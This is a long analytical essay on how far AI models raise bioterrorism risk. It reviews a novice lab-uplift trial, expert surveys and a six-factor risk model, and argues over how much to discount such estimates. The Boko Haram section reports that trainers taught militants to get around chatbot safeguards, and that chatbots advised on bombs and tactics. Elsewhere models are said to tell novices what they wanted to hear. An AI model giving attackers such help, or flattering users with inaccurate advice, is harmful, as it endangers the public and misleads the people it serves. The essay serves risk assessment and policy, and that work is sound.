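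*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure of success afterwards.

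*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Many participants said YouTube had helped them most.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. There were so few successes that a rough 95% interval includes both AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters and nearly tripling it. The trial therefore rules out an enormous benefit to novices but not a large one.

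Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* highlights a positive trend, with the AI group doing better in 16 of 17 more detailed comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 7,000. But they were not independent, since the same people did linked tasks, and a few able participants could have affected most of the results. The trend is some evidence of a modest benefit from AI.

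The trial also tested models that their makers have since replaced. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with strict biological safeguards, and said it was unsure how gains on its tests would carry over to the real world. These are companies' judgements about their own products, but they suggest that a null result from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

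Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated attackers. In exercises that Google and Anthropic ran, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by leaving out detail and telling novices what they wanted to hear.

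The anthrax letters fit this view, since the FBI blamed a government scientist. But an attacker who can already do the work does not need AI. AI makes the most difference to people who almost have the skills, such as a trained biologist who knows nothing about weapons. No public trial has measured how much AI would help such people.

### Barriers that advice cannot remove

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) surveyed specialists and found broad agreement that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and most of the core ones received between 17 and 53 answers. Respondents expected the greatest risk from people who already had skill and resources. Many interviewees thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. The laboratory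 trial's results so far are consistent with that view.

The nuclear barrier is the strongest, because AI cannot produce uranium or plutonium and no group is known to have obtained the material for a bomb. Better advice might raise Bunn's 0.4 chance that a group with the material could build a working bomb, but even raising it to 1 would only multiply his overall estimate by 2.5.

The strongest barrier to biological weapons used to be practical skill. Bajema and Zarka's view that AI cannot replace hands-on expertise now looks too strong, because o3 beat the virologists on a test designed to probe that kind of knowledge. Jasper Götting, whose team at the non-profit SecureBio built the test, was shocked by the result and came to suspect that people call such knowledge "tacit" because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience. If he is right, part of the barrier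 that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described was a lack of information, which AI can supply. The rest is dexterity and judgement at the bench, which the novices in Active Site's trial still lacked.

An attacker also needs the germ itself. A chatbot might have told Aum's biologists that their anthrax strain was harmless, but they would still have had to find a harmful one. Scientists can now build some viruses from made-to-order DNA. In 2017 a team did this with horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, for about $100,000. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and when Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.6, none of the models tested could reliably design DNA that both worked and escaped screening. But as of February 2026 American law did not require suppliers to screen orders, so this barrier depends on lawmakers as well as on what AI can do.

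Advice could have fixed poor release more easily than any other past failure. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Transformer that Aum never worked out where and how to release its sarin. Bajema and Zarka's respondents saw operational planning as one of AI's main near-term uses. Aum's sarin was also diluted, so better planning alone might not have caused a catastrophe. Still, Aum's release problems suggest that AI could help chemical attacks more than the debate about engineered viruses implies, especially since the models in Hadley's test refused few requests about improvised chemical weapons.

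### How Boko Haram uses chatbots

Glazzard and his co-authors cited the scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI. Two months later Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, showed that some of them were. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Both of its main factions had set up units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. Trainers linked to Islamic State had brought laptops and taught selected men to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and one session drew 30 to 50 people.

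Former members said that AI had made their bombs more powerful and that commanders had sent smaller units into battle on its advice. Juelich did not measure these gains, and she does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. AI's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the experienced foreign jihadists who taught the group to use it, since they could have improved the group's bombs and tactics without AI. The advice did not always help. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen men died in training, and eight made the jump.

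Attackers elsewhere have used chatbots too. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an October 2026 analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 cases worldwide in which AI served as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. Neither count is limited to CBRN weapons, and AI did not necessarily make the deadly attacks possible.

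The skeptics were therefore wrong about how quickly terrorists would take up AI, at least in Nigeria, but right about what they would use it for. The men Juelich interviewed had used it for explosives, captured weapons and tactics, as one would expect of a group that prefers reliable methods.

### Whether the people who could would want to

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ability. Bajema and Zarka argue that writing on AI and biology neglects intent, and that a threat exists only when someone can use a weapon and chooses to. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, replies that ability has always limited mass killing more than intent has, because wanting to kill many people takes no special knowledge.

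Intent and capability are harder to separate than either side suggests. Bajema and Zarka attribute terrorists' lack of interest in germ weapons partly to ordinary weapons being easier to get, use and control, so if AI made germ weapons easier too, some terrorists might become interested. Boko Haram offers slight evidence of this, since some of Juelich's interviewees said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional.

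AI would leave other reasons for restraint in place. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, observes that even Islamic State would not want an epidemic to kill its supporters. It makes an exception for cults and for people who hate society as a whole and have no followers to lose. The FBI now calls some of these people "nihilistic violent extremists". They often act alone or in small groups, so they are also the people whom cheap expert advice from AI could help most.

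The best evidence about intent comes from people who already have some of the ability to make a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and even half that rate would have produced more than 100,000 graduates since 2001. Few of them could have made a weapon, but many were far closer to being able to than the novices in Active Site's trial. Yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, so murderous intent must be very rare among these graduates.

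Malicious intent may be less rare among people without biologists' training. People who spend years earning a doctorate have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will give expertise to people who are malicious but otherwise average, and he suspects there are many of them. Nobody has counted them, and the biologists' record doesn't show how many there are, because training has already filtered that group.

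### What would change their minds

Each side could be shown wrong, though not equally soon.

| Question | Result that should worry the skeptics | Result that should reassure the alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Can novices with current AI do the laboratory work? | They succeed far more often than novices without it | A trial several times larger finds no difference |
| Does AI help trained biologists who know nothing about weapons? | They complete harmless stand-in tasks that defeated them before | They work faster but fail at the same points |
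| What do terrorists do with AI? | A group solves a problem that stopped Aum or al-Qaeda | Groups with unrestricted models still choose bombs and guns for years |
| How common is the intent? | More people with scientific skill start such projects | Skill spreads widely and attempts stay rare |

The laboratory questions are the easiest to answer. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 per group. A large enough trial would be expensive and would have to use harmless materials, but it could answer in months questions that decades of observing terrorists might not.

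Even if a study clearly found that current AI models don't make attackers more capable, Bergen could still worry about next year's models. Glazzard and his co-authors could accept clear evidence that AI does help and still doubt that terrorists would bother, so for them the decisive evidence would be a real plot. That evidence may arrive late, because Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and a competent attacker might not be arrested at all. Looking for real plots is a reasonable way to judge what terrorists do now, but the first clear evidence that the skeptics are wrong could be an attack.

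## How far to discount risk estimates built on AI capability tests

AI companies test whether their systems can answer virology questions, plan experiments or coach a beginner. These capability evaluations measure what a system can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse it and how far they would get. The same test score would imply far more risk if thousands of people wanted to start an epidemic than if nobody did.

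*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists and found no consensus on how best to model such risks, although the code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers to use "state of the art" methods. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about the gap between test results and an estimate of real-world risk. Making such an estimate requires numbers that no test of an AI system measures, and for some of them the main evidence is what terrorists have done in the past.

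### Six factors from people to deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through one scenario in detail for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. In it, one to five people acting without orders from any organisation or state make and release a contagious virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Neither Aum Shinrikyo nor the anthrax letters fit this scenario, because Aum was too large a group and anthrax does not cause epidemics.

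He multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

He uses two thresholds to account for AI. AI crosses the first if, in a trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. It crosses the second if security experts in a test rate novices' AI-assisted attack plans as "satisfactory". The arrows in the table show what he changes once AI crosses both.

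| Factor | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
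| Product: releases per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last row adds up to 0.0081 releases a year without AI and 0.0568 with it. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% he reports.

The third row of his summary tables is the share of people who succeed, but it is labelled as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The totals match only when that label is corrected. Taken literally, it would put the risk in the AI scenario at 2.7%. He also gives the success rate for the two groups without doctorates as 26% in some tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. At 50%, the risk with AI would be about 2%.

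The death figures don't match as well. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, a 0.15% risk means 3,750 deaths a year and a 1.05% risk means about 26,000, but he reports 2,000 and 14,000. The 2,000 is the median of many simulated outcomes, and the 14,000 appears to be a median too. He calls these figures "expected deaths", which should mean the average, and the average is much higher than the median when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. If the outcomes are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as his ranges suggest, the averages are about 8,000 and 58,000. A reader who discounts those averages fourfold therefore ends up with about the figures he reported.

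In the table, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI. Once AI crosses the thresholds, the graduates account for 60%, because there are so many of them. The planning threshold barely affects the calculation, since he assumes that better plans roughly offset the newcomers' lower ability.

Righetti gives wide 90% ranges for the annual risk: 0.02% to 1.4% without AI, and 0.15% to about 13% with it. Six specialists and five forecasters with excellent records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These figures are weaker support for his estimates than they seem, because the reviewers had read his draft and estimates before answering. One reviewer wrote about multiplying the factors, "I lose track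 of what I think as I work through".

The 1% is also conditional. Active Site's laboratory trial found no evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 had reached the first threshold, though it was too small to rule out that they had.

### Where the attempt rate comes from

The history of terrorism is most relevant to estimating the share of people who would try. Righetti counts anyone who puts in at least a month of serious work as trying, and he estimated the share in several ways.

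| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| People who sought germs rather than toxins, 1993–2024, about half of them graduates | 0.01 |
| Case studies since 1970, judged one by one | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since 1945 | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Followers of ideologies that might justify an epidemic | 0.0005 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for people without doctorates | 0.1 |
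| Overall estimate in the appendix | 0.001 |
| Rate that the model uses for graduates | 0.03 |

The first row uses 13 cases from the Maryland database. For the second row, a colleague, Rose Hadshar, considered whether each past group or attacker would have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one. She put the expected number of such cases at about two and a half in over fifty years. The only strong case was Aum, which falls outside the model.

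The main text seems to misstate the assassination figure. Wikipedia lists 32 plots against presidents since the Second World War. Among some 175 million American adults, that is about one plot a year for every 400 million people, as the appendix says. The main text gives 32 plots for every 400 million, which makes such plots look about thirty times as common as they are.

The model's rate for graduates is therefore three times the rate based on the most generous count of past cases, and thirty times the rate the appendix itself concludes. Righetti's reason for going higher is that public records miss people. Only about eight ricin incidents in the United States have become public this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

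Multiplying the model's rates by the number of people in each group gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in thirty years, far more than any public list contains. But he estimates that of those who put in one month, only 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If only the year-long efforts come to light, there should be about six known attempts from those thirty years. That isn't absurdly far from the record, though it still requires dozens of attempts that nobody has found.

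### Which factors the record can discount

The number of graduates comes from education statistics, and the estimated death toll of an epidemic comes from the history of natural epidemics. The record of terrorism is not evidence about either. It also provides almost no evidence about whether a released virus would spread, because no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic with a virus.

The track record of past warnings is weak evidence about abilities measured in tests. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed to produce an effective biological weapon, but they worked without AI. If a good trial shows that beginners with a current model can do the work, the cult's failure thirty years earlier is no reason to doubt the trial.

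The record does bear on the step from a trial to a real attempt. Participants in the trial that Righetti describes would have a working laboratory, up to $100,000 to spend, a cash reward for success and no police to worry about. He allows for practical obstacles, partly by using past cases: of 48 individuals in the Maryland database who sought biological agents, 10 obtained them. But he applies the trial's whole ten-point gain to everyone who tries, although by his own estimate two thirds of them would quit before three months were up. If only the 32% who last that long got the gain, the graduates' success rate in the laboratory would be about 4% instead of 11%. (AI might also speed up the work, or encourage people to keep going, and then the correction would be smaller.)

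| Change to the model | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7 times |
| AI does not encourage more people to try | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4 times |
| Only graduates who last three months benefit | 0.16% | 0.71% | 4 times |
| Appendix's attempt rate for people without doctorates, doubled by AI | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2 times |
| All attempt rates ten times lower | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7 times |

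The second row matters because a capability test can't measure whether AI will lead more people to try. Righetti assumes AI doubles the attempt rate among people without doctorates, and nearly half of the rise from 0.16% to 1.14% depends on that guess. The guess is plausible, since people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish, but it isn't based on any measurement.

Dividing every attempt rate by ten also divides the risk by ten. The risk with AI would then be slightly lower than the original model's estimate without it. But AI would still multiply the risk by seven, so someone who thinks attempts are extremely rare can agree that it would make such an epidemic several times as likely. The two sides of the debate can easily misunderstand each other when one quotes the sevenfold rise and the other quotes the 0.11% risk.

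A reader should apply this discount only once, because Righetti already used past cases to choose his attempt rate. Accepting his rate and then dividing the result by ten because no such attack has happened counts the same years without an attack twice. The better reason to lower the estimate is the gap between the rate he chose and the rates his cases gave him.

### Hazards too small for thirty years to test

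The failed warnings since the 1990s are a weak reason to discount the AI estimates. No attack on the predicted scale has happened, but the best-known failed forecasts implied an annual hazard of roughly 3% to 14%, far above the AI estimates. At 1% a year, the chance of 31 years without an attack is 73%, and at 0.15% it is 95%. The lack of an attack is therefore some evidence against Allison's forecast but almost none against Righetti's estimate.

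The events differ too, because the GovAI scenario covers only tiny groups and contagious viruses. The 1% would also apply only once AI crosses the thresholds. Even if that had happened two years ago, there would be a 98% chance of no such event so far.

Experts may already have lowered their estimates by much of the amount that critics want. In 2005, the answers of Senator Lugar's panel implied a 3.9% annual risk of a major biological attack. Twenty years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked specialists a similar question, and their median estimate was 0.3% a year. The difference is only a rough measure of how much opinion changed, because the institute's question had a much higher threshold, at least 100,000 deaths, but also counted accidents.

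### Forecasters' errors about AI

That survey also shows how estimates can err in the opposite direction. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 accomplished general forecasters. The median specialist estimated the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

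Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

By their own earlier answers, the specialists should then have raised their estimate to 1.5%. But later in 2025, when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists about a similar outbreak in 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels and the wording differed, but there is probably a deeper reason too. People who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have pictured a system that was also much better at everything else. AI passed early, without most of those other improvements, so the result meant less than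 they had assumed.

The second panel also predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial, and it overestimated how much AI would help. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

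So forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. A risk estimate depends on both, so correcting only one error would bias it. The panel also expected outbreak risk to rise more slowly than novices' success. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, it only about doubled its estimate of the outbreak risk.

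Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in general more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The boldest predictions overshot. *AI 2027* described a very rapid advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked its numbers and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

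This matters for the GovAI estimate because five of its eleven reviewers were superforecasters. Their record is a good reason to listen to them about how often terrorists try, but it gives little support for relying on their predictions of when AI will cross a threshold.

The laboratory result may not last, either. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial's transcripts in November 2026 and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right more often. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models should help more. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers look low given how fast the models have improved.

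### A large discount or a small one

The argument for a large discount starts from the number of steps a biological attack takes. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that getting information is only an early step, and that someone must also make the agent and release it to cause harm. They asked researchers to analyse all the steps instead of testing only what models know. Their finding that AI posed no immediate risk concerned the models of 2024 and is out of date, but their point about the later steps still holds.

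A skeptic could assume that people without doctorates try as rarely as the appendix concludes, that AI does not tempt more of them to try, that it helps only graduates who last three months, and that biologists with doctorates try a tenth as often as the model assumes. Together, these assumptions lower the risk with AI from 1.14% to about 0.04% a year. The skeptic can defend each one, but by choosing the low value every time, he repeats what Mueller did with his twenty tasks.

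Those who want a small discount reply that AI is changing the conditions under which past attempts were made. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. Separating the two jobs is sensible, since a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is, but the underwriters would still need some basis for estimating how often people will attempt attacks.

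A second argument is that attackers' lack of skill was never a dependable barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory. If they are right, better advice may quickly make up for that inexperience. The GovAI model also leaves out larger groups, states, accidents and germs that don't spread, so even a correct figure for lone attackers would understate the total danger from AI in biology. Righetti adds a scenario in which AI also helps identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. In that scenario, the annual risk rises only to 1.3%, but deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

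The attempt rate could be rising. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that publicity can inspire imitators. His reviewers disagreed even on whether a technical education makes people more or less likely to turn to violence. AI companies may be able to supply better evidence, because they can see what users ask. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes Anthropic's account, published that September, of five worrying cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude. These were cases of worrying research, not attempted attacks, and one company's count is not enough to calculate a rate. Still, regular reports of this kind would reveal people who gave up early, whom terrorism databases mostly miss.

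On the present evidence, the discount should be largest for people without doctorates, because the model's attempt rate for them is far higher than past cases suggest. Cutting that rate tenfold lowers the estimated risk with AI from 1.14% to 0.33% a year. That is a factor of three or four, much less than the uncertainty in the original estimate. There is less reason to cut the rate for trained biologists. In the model, one of them tries about every 22 years, and if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, one has carried out a biological attack in the past thirty years, though not with a contagious germ.

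### Acting on a discounted risk

Righetti values the 12,000 additional annual deaths in his main AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. Cutting every attempt rate tenfold reduces this to $10 billion, and a hundredfold cut reduces it to $1 billion.

Safeguards could remove much of the added risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. If the specialists are right about that reduction, the measures are worth roughly $9 billion a year after a tenfold discount and $900 million after a hundredfold one. Nobody has measured the reduction, though, and open-weight models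 would make it smaller because users can strip out their safeguards.

The size of the discount matters more for drastic measures. Suppose a government banned the use of capable AI in biology, delaying treatments that would have saved 5,000 lives a year. On the published figures, the ban would still prevent more deaths than it caused. After a tenfold discount, it would prevent at most 1,200 deaths a year, less than a quarter of the number it caused. Righetti himself favours targeted safeguards over broad restrictions, and compares them to requiring seat belts rather than banning cars.

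He also argues that crossing his thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. After a tenfold discount, the expected number of additional deaths would barely reach that level. But the definition depends only on how bad an event is, so an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people meets it however unlikely it is. A company that used the definition alone would have to guard against every such possibility, as Mowatt-Larssen once asked governments to do.

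A capability test can help decide when to introduce safeguards, even if nobody trusts the risk estimate based on it. AI is more likely to change laboratory ability quickly than any other factor in the model, and a trial can measure that ability within months. A company or government could therefore prepare safeguards now and introduce them when a trial shows that novices have crossed a stated threshold. The threshold would have to be low enough to leave time to act, since forecasters expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s, but it did so in 2025.
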